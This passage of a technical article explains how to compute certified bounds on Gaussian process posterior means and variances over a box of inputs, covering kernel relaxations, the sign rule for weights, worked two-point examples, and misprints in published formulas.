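# Certified bounds on Gaussian process predictions over a region of inputs

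## Gaussian process predictions and what it means to certify them over a region

A Gaussian process (GP) is a probability distribution over functions. In regression, it gives a prediction at every input, together with a variance that measures how uncertain the prediction is. Engineers fit GPs to simulations and experiments that are too expensive to run thousands of times, then use the fitted model to search for promising designs or as part of a controller. An ordinary prediction is for a single input. Often, though, the user knows only that the input lies somewhere in a region, and needs to know how low or high the prediction and its variance can go there. Certified bounds are limits on these two quantities that are proven to hold at every input in the region.

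### The model and its two equations

Rasmussen and Williams (2006), in *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning*, the standard textbook, define a GP as a family of random variables, one for each input, such that any finite selection of them follows a joint Gaussian distribution. A function called the kernel, k(x, x′), supplies the prior covariance between the function's values at x and x′. The most common choice is the squared exponential kernel:

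k(x, x′) = σ_f² exp(−|x − x′|² / (2ℓ²))

The function's values at two nearby inputs have a covariance near σ_f², so they are nearly equal. As the inputs move apart, the covariance falls towards zero. The lengthscale ℓ is roughly how far the input must move before the function can change much. The signal variance σ_f² sets how much the function typically differs from its prior mean. Each measurement y_i is the function's value at x_i plus independent Gaussian noise of variance σ_n².

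Conditioning on N measurements turns the prior into a posterior, which is again a GP. Let K be the N × N matrix with entries k(x_i, x_j), let S = (K + σ_n² I)⁻¹, let α = S y, and let k_x be the column of the N values k(x, x_i). With a prior mean of zero, the posterior mean and variance at x are

m(x) = Σ_i α_i k(x, x_i)

v(x) = k(x, x) − k_xᵀ S k_x

(A nonzero prior mean is subtracted from the outputs before computing α and added back to m.) The mean is a sum of N bumps, one centred on each training input, with the weights α_i as their heights. The variance is the prior variance minus the part explained by the data. It depends on the training inputs but not on the outputs y. It describes uncertainty about the function itself; a new noisy measurement at x has variance v(x) + σ_n².

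In their chapter *Regression*, Rasmussen and Williams train an approximate GP on 44,484 examples from a robot arm with seven joints, to predict the torque at one joint from the position, velocity and acceleration of all seven. Its squared error was 1.1% of the variance of the torque, compared with 7.5% for linear regression and 10.4% for a physical model that treats the arm as rigid bodies. The real arm is light, hydraulic and somewhat flexible, which violates the physical model's assumptions. A controller can use such predictions to choose torques along a planned path and use feedback to correct the remaining errors.

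The lengthscale, signal variance and noise variance are called hyperparameters, and the predictions depend heavily on them. Rasmussen and Williams drew data from a GP with a lengthscale of 1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1. When they fixed the lengthscale at 0.3, the best-fitting noise fell to 0.00005, and the model explained the difference between two neighbouring measurements as a sharp swing in the function. When they fixed it at 3, the noise rose to 0.89, and the model explained the same data as a slowly varying function with heavy noise. A certificate covers only one such fitted model. Tang, Kudva and colleagues (2026), in *An Efficient Spatial Branch-and-Bound Algorithm for Global Optimization*, explicitly assume that the training data, noise variance and kernel hyperparameters stay fixed while the algorithm searches for the lowest value of the mean.

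### Where the region comes from

In the simplest case, the region comes from sensor error. If a position sensor reads 0.25 with an error of at most 0.25, the true position is in [0, 0.5]. *Set-based State Estimation for Unknown Dynamical Systems from Noisy Output Data* (2026) allows both measurement noise with known hard limits and noise with a specified distribution. Only hard limits give a region that certainly contains the input. Gaussian noise can produce errors of any size, so a bounded region contains the input only with some probability below one.

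Manufacturing tolerances produce regions too. A plant rarely runs exactly at the recommended set point, so *A human-in-the-loop Bayesian optimization framework for constraint-aware bioprocess development* (2026) favours recipes whose worst result within a given distance is still good. *Maximally Robust Satisficing Bayesian Optimization* (Kinnunen, Mikkola and colleagues, 2026) instead fixes a minimum acceptable quality t and looks for the design x with the largest radius r such that f(x + δ) ≥ t for every perturbation δ shorter than r. Its algorithm estimates this radius from functions sampled from the model and from points sampled along the contour f = t. This works well for finding good designs, but it does not prove that a given design tolerates a given error.

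In control, the region is often a set of states. In *Formal verification of unknown dynamical systems via Gaussian process regression*, Jackson, Laurenti and colleagues (2022) learn how a system moves from one state to the next and divide the state space into finitely many cells. Any guarantee about a cell must hold for every state in it, so they need the full set of posterior means over the cell and the largest posterior standard deviation there.

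In the fourth case, an attacker can move a test input x₀ anywhere within a region T around it. Patanè, Blaas and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Gaussian Processes*, call a regression model δ-robust at x₀ if |m(x₀) − m(x)| ≤ δ for every x in T.

Most methods take T to be an axis-aligned box, an interval for each coordinate. This is enough to handle other shapes, since a finite number of boxes can cover any closed and bounded region, and the smallest of their lower bounds is a valid lower bound for the whole region. A single box can be much larger than the region it covers. A ball of radius r fits inside a box of side 2r, but in ten dimensions it fills only about 0.25% of that box. A bound over the box must also hold in the corners outside the ball, so it can be looser than a bound over the ball alone.

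### A two-point example

A Gaussian process small enough to check by hand illustrates the problem. Its kernel is k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)²/2), so the lengthscale and signal variance are both 1. The training inputs are 0 and 1, both with output 1, the noise variance is 0.1, and the region is T = [0, 0.5].

The matrix K + 0.1 I has 1.1 on its diagonal and exp(−1/2) = 0.6065 off it. Its inverse S has 1.3062 on the diagonal and −0.7202 off it, and α = (0.5860, 0.5860). The two equations become

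m(x) = 0.5860 [exp(−x²/2) + exp(−(x − 1)²/2)]

v(x) = 1 − 1.3062 [exp(−x²) + exp(−(x − 1)²)] + 1.4405 exp(−x²/2 − (x − 1)²/2)

| x | k(x, 0) | k(x, 1) | mean m(x) | variance v(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0000 | 0.6065 | 0.9414 | 0.0869 |
| 0.15 | 0.9888 | 0.6968 | 0.9877 | 0.0811 |
| 0.25 | 0.9692 | 0.7548 | 1.0103 | 0.0825 |
| 0.5 | 0.8825 | 0.8825 | 1.0343 | 0.0873 |

The mean increases from x = 0 to x = 0.5. Its slope is proportional to (1 − x) exp(−(1 − x)²/2) − x exp(−x²/2), which is positive for 0 ≤ x < 0.5 because t exp(−t²/2) increases for t between 0 and 1. The true range of the mean over T is therefore [0.9414, 1.0343].

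The variance falls from the training input 0 to a minimum of about 0.0811 near x = 0.15, then rises to 0.0873 at the midpoint. It falls at first because the measurement at 0 is noisy, and moving slightly to the right brings the second measurement closer while the first stays almost as informative. The true range of the variance is therefore about [0.0811, 0.0873].

### Why a grid proves nothing

Evaluating the model at many points of T and recording the extremes can underestimate these ranges. For example, checking only the two ends of T happens to give the correct range for the mean, but for the variance it gives 0.0869 to 0.0873, when the true range is about eighteen times as wide. The user cannot tell from the computed values which of the two ranges is wrong.

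A finer grid makes such a miss less likely but can't rule it out, because the values between the points remain unchecked. Ruling it out requires a limit on how fast the prediction can change. Finer grids also become impractical as the number of inputs grows. In *Robustness Guarantees for Bayesian Inference with Gaussian Processes*, Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2018) compared their proven bounds with sampling on a problem with two inputs, drawing 10,000 functions and evaluating each on a 45 by 45 grid of 2,025 points. They describe the sampling result as only an empirical under-approximation. The same spacing with ten inputs would take about 3.4 × 10¹⁶ points, and they judged a fine enough grid infeasible for their experiments on image patches.

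### Four targets, soundness and tightness

The targets of certification over T are the minimum and maximum of the posterior mean and of the posterior variance. In the two-point example, the mean ranges from 0.9414 to 1.0343 and the variance from 0.0811 to 0.0873. Few tasks need all four values. Patanè and colleagues define robustness of a regression model using only the minimum and maximum of the mean. Jackson and colleagues also need the maximum variance. Certifying a GP classifier, which passes the predictive distribution through a further function to get a class probability, can require the minimum variance as well.

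Numbers L and U are sound bounds on the posterior mean m over T if L ≤ m(x) ≤ U for every x in T. Sound bounds on the variance are defined the same way. Some methods replace the kernel with a piecewise-linear approximation and solve the resulting problem exactly. Tang and colleagues point out that this gives the optimum of the approximation, which is not necessarily the optimum of the original mean. The resulting bound may not be sound unless the method also accounts for the approximation error.

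Sound bounds are easy to find if they don't have to be tight. The variance always lies between 0 and the prior variance, which is 1 in the example. The kernel in the example lies between 0 and 1 and both weights are 0.5860, so the mean lies between 0 and 0.5860 + 0.5860 = 1.1720. These bounds are correct for every input on the real line, but they are too loose to be of much use on T. The gap of a bound is its distance from the true extreme, which here is 0.9414 for the lower bound on the mean and 0.1377 for the upper bound.

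How large a gap a user can tolerate depends on the requirement. Suppose the mean must stay within 0.1 of 0.9414, its value at x₀ = 0, throughout T. This requirement holds, because the mean departs from 0.9414 by at most 0.0929. Proving it requires an upper bound no greater than 1.0414, which allows a gap of about 0.007. An upper bound of 1.05 is sound but too loose to prove the requirement. Failing to prove the requirement is not evidence of a violation, since only a point of T where the mean differs from 0.9414 by more than 0.1 would refute it.

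Evaluated points also give a lower bound on the maximum. The mean is 1.0103 at x = 0.25, so its maximum over T is at least 1.0103. A certified upper bound of 1.05 is therefore at most 0.0397 above the true maximum. Patanè and colleagues call the proven outer bounds over-approximations and the values found at points inside T under-approximations, and they shrink the gap between the two until it meets a chosen tolerance.

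### Why the exact extremes are hard to find

Although m and v have closed formulas, their extremes over the region generally do not. Patanè and colleagues observe that finding the extremes exactly means solving a non-linear optimisation problem to global optimality, for which no general method exists.

If a function is convex, any local minimum is also the global one, so an algorithm can move downhill and rely on the point where it stops. But a squared exponential bump is concave within one lengthscale of its centre and convex beyond that. A sum of many such bumps can therefore have a separate local minimum between every few training points, and an algorithm that moves downhill stops at whichever one is nearest its start.

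The weights α_i can also have different signs, even when all the outputs are positive. If the second output in the two-point example were 0.5 instead of 1, the weights would be 0.9461 and −0.0671. The mean is then a bump minus a small bump, so bounding it from below requires a lower bound on the first bump and an upper bound on the second. Tang and colleagues add that with many training points, large terms of opposite sign can nearly cancel. The sum is then small, but the errors from bounding each term separately do not cancel, so the bound on the sum can be very loose.

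For the variance, the quadratic form k_xᵀ S k_x is convex as a function of the kernel values, because S is positive definite. The kernel values are themselves curved functions of x, however, and convexity does not survive the substitution. Even the two-point example shows this. With u = x − 0.5, the slope of the variance vanishes where

1.3062 sinh u = 2u (1.3062 cosh u − 0.7202)

One solution is u = 0, the peak at the midpoint. The dip is another solution, near u = −0.35, which has to be found by numerical search. With hundreds of training points and several inputs, there may be very many such solutions and no way of knowing that a search has found them all. Certified methods therefore prove bounds on either side of the extremes instead of computing them exactly.

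### Neighbouring questions

The formulas for m and v are fixed, so computing their ranges over T involves no chance. Cardelli and colleagues use those ranges to bound a different quantity, the probability that a function drawn from the posterior stays within given limits everywhere in T. The distance between the model and the true function is a third quantity, and bounding it requires an assumption about the true function. For example, *Optimal uncertainty bounds for multivariate kernel regression under bounded noise* (2026) assumes a known limit on the function's RKHS norm, a measure of size and roughness that the kernel defines.

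### Origin of the method

Bounds of this kind did not begin as a safety tool. Jones, Schonlau and Welch (1998), in *Efficient Global Optimization of Expensive Black-Box Functions*, wanted to minimise functions such as the output of a car crash simulation that may run for twenty hours. They chose each new experiment by its expected improvement: the average amount, under the GP's prediction, by which the new result would fall below the best value so far, f_min, with results above f_min counting as zero. Writing s = √v and z = (f_min − m)/s, with Φ and φ for the standard normal distribution function and density, this is

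EI = (f_min − m) Φ(z) + s φ(z)

Expected improvement (EI) has many peaks separated by long flat stretches, so repeated local searches can miss the highest one. Earlier work by Cox and John had enumerated a fine grid, but Jones and colleagues dismissed this approach as limited to one or two dimensions. They noticed that the derivative of EI is −Φ(z) with respect to the mean m and φ(z) with respect to the standard error s, so EI increases as m falls and as s rises. Putting a lower bound on m and an upper bound on s over a box into the formula therefore gives an upper bound on EI over that box. These bounds let them discard boxes and locate the maximum with a guarantee. They also warned that the formulas treat estimated hyperparameters as the true ones, which probably makes the standard error slightly too small when data are few, and a certified bound on the variance has the same error.

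Twenty years later, Cardelli and colleagues used the construction to study robustness. Jones and colleagues had worked with one family of kernels, and their fast bound on the mean covered only the squared exponential. Cardelli and colleagues extended the idea to any kernel that applies a smooth function to a simple function of the two inputs, such as their squared distance. The ReLU kernel, which describes certain very wide neural networks, has this form. Patanè and colleagues later showed how to write the Matérn, rational quadratic and periodic kernels in this form, along with sums and products of them.

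## Bounding a single kernel value over a box

The posterior mean and variance depend on x only through the kernel values k(x, x_1), …, k(x, x_N) and the prior variance k(x, x), which is constant for most common kernels. The first step in computing certified bounds on a prediction is therefore to find the minimum and maximum of k(x, x_i) over all x in the box T, for a fixed training input x_i.

### Nearest and farthest points

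The squared exponential and Matérn kernels depend on x only through its distance from x_i, with each coordinate divided by its own lengthscale ℓ_j. Write D for the square of this scaled distance:

D = Σ_j (x_j − x_ij)² / ℓ_j²

These kernels fall as D grows. The largest kernel value over T is therefore at the point of T nearest to x_i, and the smallest is at the farthest point. Tang and colleagues find both points one coordinate at a time. If T covers the interval [L_j, U_j] in coordinate j, then

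near_j = 0 if x_ij lies in [L_j, U_j], and otherwise the distance from x_ij to the closer end

far_j = the larger of |L_j − x_ij| and |U_j − x_ij|

D_min = Σ_j near_j² / ℓ_j² and D_max = Σ_j far_j² / ℓ_j²

This works because the coordinates of a point in a box can vary independently, so the sum is smallest when every term is smallest. For example, let T be the square [0, 0.5] × [0, 0.5], let x_i = (1, 0.2), and let both lengthscales be 1. The first coordinate has near = 0.5 and far = 1. The second has near = 0, because 0.2 lies inside the interval, and far = 0.3. So D ranges from 0.25 to 1.09, and the value of a squared exponential kernel with signal variance 1 lies between exp(−0.545) = 0.5798 and exp(−0.125) = 0.8825.

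In the two-point example, T = [0, 0.5] and the training inputs are 0 and 1. The distance to 0 runs from 0 to 0.5, so k(x, 0) lies in [0.8825, 1]. The distance to 1 runs from 0.5 to 1, so k(x, 1) lies in [0.6065, 0.8825].

These constants are the tightest possible for a single kernel value, because the kernel attains each one somewhere in T. They can give loose bounds when a formula combines several kernel values. In the example, k(x, 0) reaches its maximum at x = 0 and k(x, 1) reaches its maximum at x = 0.5. The constants allow both maxima at once, although no single x gives both. This looseness is called the dependency problem, and it comes from treating quantities that depend on the same x as if they varied independently. To reduce it, the bounds must track how each kernel value changes with x.

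### Tangents and chords

The standard way to keep that record is to write the kernel as a function of one number, k(x, x_i) = ψ(φ(x, x_i)), where φ is a sum over coordinates. For the squared exponential kernel, φ is the squared distance D and ψ(D) = σ_f² exp(−D/2). The method then bounds ψ from below and above by straight lines in φ. Each line is a relaxation, meaning a simpler function that lies wholly on one side of the function it replaces.

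The curve exp(−D/2) is convex: it bends upwards everywhere. A tangent to a convex curve never rises above it, so any tangent is a lower bound. A chord, the straight line joining two points of the curve, never falls below the curve between those points. The chord between D_min and D_max is therefore an upper bound over T. With D_mid halfway between D_min and D_max, the two lines are

lower: ψ(D_mid) + ψ′(D_mid) (D − D_mid)

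upper: ψ(D_min) + [(ψ(D_max) − ψ(D_min)) / (D_max − D_min)] (D − D_min)

For the training input 0, D = x² runs from 0 to 0.25 and the tangent touches the curve at 0.125. For the training input 1, D = (x − 1)² runs from 0.25 to 1 and the tangent touches at 0.625. This gives, for every x in T,

0.9981 − 0.4697 x² ≤ k(x, 0) ≤ 1 − 0.4700 x²

0.9602 − 0.3658 (x − 1)² ≤ k(x, 1) ≤ 0.9745 − 0.3680 (x − 1)²

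The bounds are linear in D and quadratic in x, so they are easy to add up and minimise. They also follow the kernel closely. The two bounds on k(x, 0) are at most 0.0019 apart, while the constant bounds 0.8825 and 1 are 0.1175 apart. For k(x, 1), the gap is at most 0.0137, compared with 0.2760 for the constant bounds.

The difference between the two training inputs comes from the width of the interval. The error of either line is at most the largest value of ψ″ on the interval times (D_max − D_min)²/8. Halving the interval therefore cuts this bound to a quarter or less, but only roughly halves the distance between the two constants.

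At x = 0, the tangent gives a lower bound of 0.5944 on k(x, 1), which is worse than the constant bound of 0.6065. A method can compute both bounds and use the higher one at the end of the calculation. Tang and colleagues instead take the higher of two tangents, one touching at each end of the interval. This bound is exact at both ends, and for k(x, 1) its largest error is 0.0129, near the middle. But it has a corner, so a solver has to handle it as two pieces.

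For a distant training input, linear bounds on the kernel are barely tighter than constant ones. If the nearest point of the box is five lengthscales from x_i, the squared exponential kernel is below 0.000004 σ_f² throughout the box, so constant bounds are enough.

### A misprint in the published formula

The tangent at the midpoint φ_C of the interval [φ_L, φ_U] is the line a + bφ with slope b = ψ′(φ_C) and intercept a = ψ(φ_C) − b φ_C. Patanè and colleagues print the intercept as ψ(φ_L) − b φ_L in both the 2021 preprint and the 2022 journal article. This is evidently a slip, since their text describes the tangent at the midpoint. The printed line has the midpoint's slope but passes through the curve at φ_L, so it is not a lower bound.

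For k(x, 1), the printed formula gives 0.9739 − 0.3658 D. At D = 0.625 this is 0.7453, while the kernel is 0.7316. The line is above the kernel everywhere on the interval except at the left end. With the weights of the two-point example, the same mistake in both terms would give a lower bound of 0.9423 on the posterior mean over T, although the mean at x = 0 is 0.9414. Cardelli and colleagues had earlier described the tangent correctly in words, and Tang and colleagues print the intercept at the point of contact.

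### Matérn kernels and inflection points

Matérn kernels produce rougher functions than the squared exponential. With r = √D for the scaled distance and signal variance 1, the common ones are

Matérn-1/2: exp(−r)

Matérn-3/2: (1 + √3 r) exp(−√3 r)

Matérn-5/2: (1 + √5 r + 5r²/3) exp(−√5 r)

Tang and colleagues bound these kernels by lines in r. As functions of r, Matérn-3/2 and Matérn-5/2 are concave up to an inflection point and convex beyond it. The inflection point is at r = 1/√3 ≈ 0.577 for Matérn-3/2 and r = (1 + √5)/(2√5) ≈ 0.724 for Matérn-5/2. Before it, the chord is the lower bound and the tangent is the upper bound, and after it these roles swap.

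Using the chord as an upper bound, as for the squared exponential, can give a false bound for Matérn-3/2. On the interval from r = 0 to r = 0.5, the chord at r = 0.25 is 0.8924 and the kernel is 0.9294, so the bound would be too low by 0.037. When an interval contains the inflection point, Tang and colleagues split it there and treat each side separately.

Using the squared distance D avoids having to track an inflection point. *Global optimization of Gaussian processes* (Schweidtmann, Bongartz and colleagues, 2020) shows that all three Matérn kernels, like the squared exponential, are convex functions of D. For the two smoother kernels, the derivatives with respect to D confirm this. The slope is −(3/2) exp(−√(3D)) for Matérn-3/2 and −(5/6)(1 + √(5D)) exp(−√(5D)) for Matérn-5/2, and both increase towards zero as D grows. Because the kernels are convex, a tangent is always a lower bound and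 a chord is always an upper bound between its endpoints.

For Matérn-1/2, the distance r is a better variable than the squared distance D. As a function of D the kernel is exp(−√D), which is still convex but has an infinite slope at D = 0. On T = [0, 0.5] with a training input at 0, the tangent at the midpoint in D is 0.174 below the kernel at x = 0, while the midpoint tangent in r is only 0.027 below it. But r, unlike D, is not a sum over coordinates. With more than one input, Tang and colleagues have to keep r² = D as a separate constraint, which makes the optimisation problem non-convex.

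Schweidtmann and colleagues also found that general-purpose rules for bounding formulas give loose bounds on Matérn-3/2 and Matérn-5/2. Such rules bound each factor of a product separately and then combine the results. As the distance r increases from 0 to 0.5, the Matérn-3/2 factor 1 + √3 r rises from 1 to 1.866, while exp(−√3 r) falls from 1 to 0.4206. Multiplying the extremes gives the range [0.4206, 1.866], but the kernel itself stays within [0.7849, 1]. Schweidtmann and colleagues examined more refined rules, which are tighter than this multiplication but still loose, so they built the exact curve and its chord into their solver.

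### Which kernels qualify

Patanè and colleagues state the requirements on a kernel as a definition, the bounded kernel decomposition. A kernel has one on T if k(x, x′) = ψ(φ(x, x′)) and the following hold:

1. φ is a sum of terms, one for each coordinate, and each term is continuously differentiable.
2. ψ is continuously differentiable and has finitely many inflection points.
3. For any weights c_1, …, c_N and training inputs x_1, …, x_N, there is a computable number U(c) that is at least as large as Σ_i c_i φ(x, x_i) for every x in T.

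The third condition is needed to bound a sum over training points. For a single training input, the weight 1 gives an upper limit on φ and the weight −1 gives a lower limit. For kernels based on squared distance, U(c) is the exact maximum, because the weighted sum splits into one parabola per coordinate. The earlier version by Cardelli and colleagues required the exact maximum for every kernel, but the journal version accepts any upper bound, so it also covers the periodic kernel.

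Patanè and colleagues also produce a single line when ψ has an inflection point. Suppose ψ is concave on the left part of the interval and convex on the right. They take the chord of the left part and a tangent to the right part, and extend both over the whole interval. The lower bound is the line from the smaller of their two values at the left end to the tangent's value at the right end. It is never above the tangent. On the left part it is also never above the chord, because it is no higher than the chord at either end of that part. With more inflection points, they repeat this merging from left to right.

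A kernel with a kink cannot satisfy the definition, because the first two conditions make k(x, x_i) a composition of smooth functions and therefore smooth in each coordinate of x. The Brownian motion kernel, min(x, x′), fails because it has a kink at x = x′. Matérn-1/2 also fails whenever a training input lies inside T, even though the journal article gives one formula for all half-integer Matérn kernels. The tangent and chord still give valid bounds for Matérn-1/2, since they need only convexity, but the proof that the bounds converge as the box shrinks assumes that ψ is smooth.

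If a kernel stretches the input along a tilted direction, its squared distance contains products such as x_1 x_2 and is therefore not a sum over coordinates. Rotating the inputs removes the products but also tilts the box, so one or more axis-aligned boxes must cover the tilted one.

The table lists each kernel with the shape of its ψ. The shape determines which line bounds ψ from above and which from below. The table leaves out constant factors such as the signal variance.

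| Kernel | φ | ψ | Shape of ψ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared exponential | D | exp(−φ/2) | convex, decreasing |
| Rational quadratic | D | (1 + φ/2)^(−a), with a > 0 | convex, decreasing |
| Matérn-3/2 and 5/2 | D | formulas above with r = √φ | convex, decreasing |
| Periodic | Σ_j θ_j sin²(p_j (x_j − x_ij)) | exp(−φ/2) | convex, decreasing |
| Linear | Σ_j (x_j − θ_j)(x_ij − θ_j) | φ | straight line |
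| ReLU, one hidden layer | k_1 + k_2 (x · x_i) | √(1 − φ²) + φ(π − arccos φ), plus a constant | convex, increasing |
| Cosine | Σ_j w_j (x_j − x_ij) | cos φ | alternately concave and convex |

The periodic kernel does not fall steadily with distance, so the nearest and farthest points of the box no longer give its extremes, and the sine terms have to be bounded directly. In each coordinate, the minimum of sin² is 0 if the interval of angles contains a multiple of π, and the maximum is 1 if it contains an odd multiple of π/2. If either condition fails, the corresponding extreme is at an end of the interval. Adding these limits over the coordinates gives the exact range of φ for one training input. With many training inputs, Patanè and colleagues maximise each input's terms separately, so U(c) can be too high, but the excess vanishes as the box shrinks.

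The ReLU kernel comes from wide neural networks in which each unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Cardelli and colleagues scale every input to length one, which reduces the kernel to a function of the dot product x · x_i. Over a box, the dot product is largest when each coordinate x_j takes its upper end where x_ij is positive and its lower end where x_ij is negative. The slope of ψ is π − arccos φ, which rises from 0 to π, so ψ is convex and increasing, and the tangent is again the lower bound. Each further layer applies another increasing convex function, so the result stays convex. Cardelli and colleagues used the kernel of a network with two hidden layers in their main tests on images of handwritten digits. The simplified formula holds only for inputs of length one, so the box has to enclose the scaled inputs rather than the raw ones.

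### Sums and products of kernels

Users often combine kernels, for instance by adding a linear trend to a squared exponential kernel. For a sum with non-negative weights, the weighted sum of the individual kernels' lower bounds is a lower bound on the combined kernel, and likewise for the upper bounds.

Products need more care. Let A and B be two kernel values with A in [A_L, A_U] and B in [B_L, B_U]. Since A − A_L and B − B_L are never negative, neither is their product, and nor is the product of A_U − A and B − B_L. Multiplying out gives the inequalities that Patanè and colleagues take from McCormick's 1976 work on optimisation:

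AB ≥ A_L B + B_L A − A_L B_L

AB ≤ A_U B + B_L A − A_U B_L

The right-hand sides are weighted sums of A and B, so the rule for sums applies. In the two-point example, the two kernel values are A = k(x, 0) and B = k(x, 1). At x = 0.25 their product is 0.7316, and the inequalities give bounds of 0.7188 and 0.7362. Replacing A and B by their own tangents and chords loosens these bounds slightly. If a weight such as A_L is negative, which can happen when one factor is a cosine, the lower bound on the product needs the upper bound on B instead of the lower one.

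Spectral kernels add up several terms, each a squared exponential kernel multiplied by a cosine. The cosine has an inflection point at every odd multiple of π/2, so its bounding lines can be loose on a wide box. For φ between π/4 and π, the merged lower line falls to −1.26 at the right end, although a cosine is never below −1. If the box is small enough that φ crosses no inflection point, the ordinary tangent and chord rules apply.

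Patanè and colleagues note that spectral kernels can approximate any kernel as closely as desired, and they also cover a non-stationary version, in which the covariance depends on where the two inputs are and not only on their difference. The method can therefore be applied to other kernels through a spectral approximation, but the certificate then holds only for the GP with the approximate kernel. Extending it to the original GP requires a bound on how much the replacement changes the predictions, including through its effect on the matrix S and the weights α.

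## Bounding the posterior mean

The posterior mean is a weighted sum of kernel values, m(x) = Σ_i α_i k(x, x_i). Once each kernel value has a lower and an upper bound over the box T, multiplying these bounds by the weights and adding them up gives bounds on the mean. The sign of each weight determines which kernel bound to use.

### The sign rule

Suppose l_i(x) ≤ k(x, x_i) ≤ u_i(x) for every x in T, where l_i and u_i are constants or functions of x. To bound the mean from below, use l_i for each training input with α_i ≥ 0 and u_i for each one with α_i < 0:

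m(x) ≥ Σ_{α_i ≥ 0} α_i l_i(x) + Σ_{α_i < 0} α_i u_i(x)

To bound it from above, swap l_i and u_i.

When α_i ≥ 0, multiplying l_i(x) ≤ k(x, x_i) by α_i gives α_i l_i(x) ≤ α_i k(x, x_i). When α_i < 0, multiplying k(x, x_i) ≤ u_i(x) by α_i reverses the inequality and gives α_i u_i(x) ≤ α_i k(x, x_i). Adding the inequalities for all N training inputs at the same x gives the bound. Tang and colleagues prove the rule in this form, and *GP3* (2020) applies it to bounds on the kernel's derivatives to bound how fast the mean can change.

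Ignoring the signs of the weights can give false bounds. In the two-point example with outputs 1 and 0.5, the weights are 0.9461 and −0.0671. Over T = [0, 0.5], k(x, 0) lies in [0.8825, 1] and k(x, 1) lies in [0.6065, 0.8825]. Using the lower kernel bound for both terms gives 0.9461 × 0.8825 − 0.0671 × 0.6065 = 0.7942, which is not a valid lower bound because the mean at x = 0.5 is 0.7757. The sign rule instead uses the upper bound on k(x, 1), 0.8825, because its weight is negative, and gives the sound lower bound 0.7757.

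### Constant bounds

The simplest choice for l_i and u_i is the pair of constants given by the farthest and nearest points of the box. In the original two-point example, where both outputs are 1 and both weights are 0.5860, the bounds are

lower: 0.5860 × (0.8825 + 0.6065) = 0.8725

upper: 0.5860 × (1 + 0.8825) = 1.1031

The true range is [0.9414, 1.0343], so each bound is off by 0.0689 and the certified range is about 2.5 times as wide. The bounds are loose because of the dependency problem. As x moves right, the first kernel value falls while the second rises, so the changes partly cancel in the mean but not in the bounds.

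The problem does not arise if all the terms rise or fall together. With outputs 1 and 0.5, the negative weight makes both terms fall as x increases, so the constants give the exact range, [0.7757, 0.9054]. With many training inputs scattered around a box, some terms will almost always rise while others fall.

### Adding lines in the squared distance

Replacing the constants with the tangents and chords of the previous section removes most of this looseness, because the bounds then keep track of x. Write the line for training input i as a_i + b_i φ(x, x_i). For the squared exponential kernel, φ is the scaled squared distance. The lower bound on the mean uses a tangent when α_i ≥ 0 and a chord when α_i < 0. With c_i = α_i b_i, the sign rule gives

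m(x) ≥ Σ_i α_i a_i + Σ_i c_i φ(x, x_i)

The second sum is a quadratic function of x with no products between coordinates. It splits into one parabola per coordinate:

Σ_i c_i φ(x, x_i) = Σ_j (C x_j² − 2 P_j x_j + Q_j) / ℓ_j²

where C = Σ_i c_i, P_j = Σ_i c_i x_ij and Q_j = Σ_i c_i x_ij².

Over a box, the minimum of this sum is the sum of the minima over each coordinate. If C > 0, each parabola opens upwards and has its lowest point at x_j = P_j / C. If this point is outside the interval [L_j, U_j], the minimum is at the nearer end. If C ≤ 0, the minimum is at one of the two ends, so we evaluate both. This step is exact, so the only error comes from replacing the kernel by lines. Computing the bound for one box takes time proportional to the number of training inputs times the number of coordinates. The same calculation works for the rational quadratic, Matérn-3/2 and Matérn-5/2 kernels.

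In the two-point example, adding the two tangents and the two chords, each times 0.5860, gives

lower: 0.9332 + 0.4287 x − 0.4896 x²

upper: 0.9414 + 0.4312 x − 0.4910 x²

The lower parabola opens downwards, so its minimum over the interval is the smaller of its endpoint values, 0.9332 at x = 0 and 1.0252 at x = 0.5. The upper parabola peaks at x = 0.439 with the value 1.0361. The certified range is therefore [0.9332, 1.0361], with gaps of 0.0082 and 0.0018, compared with 0.0689 for the constants.

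A limit on the gap can be computed in advance. If the line for training input i is never more than e_i away from the kernel, the bound on the mean is within Σ_i |α_i| e_i of the true extreme. Here this sum is at most 0.0102.

The user can also choose where each tangent touches the curve. In the example, the lower parabola has its minimum at x = 0, where the squared distances to the two training inputs are 0 and 1. Moving the points of contact to those values gives the parabola 0.9414 + 0.3554 x − 0.4707 x². Its minimum over T is 0.9414, the true minimum of the mean. Tang and colleagues leave a systematic comparison of single and several tangents to future work.

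In 1998, Jones and colleagues used the parabola method, with tangents at the midpoint, as their fast bound. They also tried a linear program that treats every kernel value as a separate variable. It replaces both the logarithm of the kernel value and the squared differences with straight lines, while the parabola method keeps the squares exact. The linear program usually gave a weaker bound on the mean and took longer, so they dropped it.

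### The general formula and an error in the preprint

For other kernels, the minimum of Σ_i c_i φ(x, x_i) may not have a closed form. The bounded kernel decomposition then supplies U(c), its upper limit on this sum over T. Applying U to the negated coefficients gives a lower limit, since −U(−c) ≤ Σ_i c_i φ(x, x_i). The correct bounds are

lower: Σ_i α_i a_i − U(−α_1 b_1, …, −α_N b_N)

upper: Σ_i α_i a′_i + U(α_1 b′_1, …, α_N b′_N)

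where a_i and b_i come from the lines that the sign rule picks for the lower bound, and a′_i and b′_i from those it picks for the upper bound.

In the 2021 preprint, Patanè and colleagues' proposition for the bound omits the weights α_i and uses U, an upper limit, where the smallest value is needed. A lemma in the appendix scales the coefficients correctly. Even with the weights restored, using U in the two-point example would give the maximum of the lower parabola, 1.0271, as a lower bound on the mean, although the mean is 0.9414 at x = 0.

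### Large weights of opposite sign

The gap depends on the sizes of the weights, and these can be far larger than the outputs. By definition (K + σ_n² I) α = y, and K α is the vector of posterior means at the training inputs. Subtracting gives

α_i = (y_i − m(x_i)) / σ_n²

Each weight is the model's error at a training point divided by the noise variance. If the noise variance is 0.0001, an error of 0.001 gives a weight of 10.

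Such weights are typical when training inputs are close together and the noise is low. Suppose the training inputs are 0 and 0.1, with outputs 1 and 1.1 and the same kernel as before. With a noise variance of 0.1, the weights are 0.025 and 0.977, and the model treats the difference between the outputs as mostly noise. With a noise variance of 0.0001, the weights are −9.30 and 10.35. The posterior mean must now rise by about 0.1 between two points where both kernel bumps are close to 1, which requires a large multiple of the small difference between the bumps.

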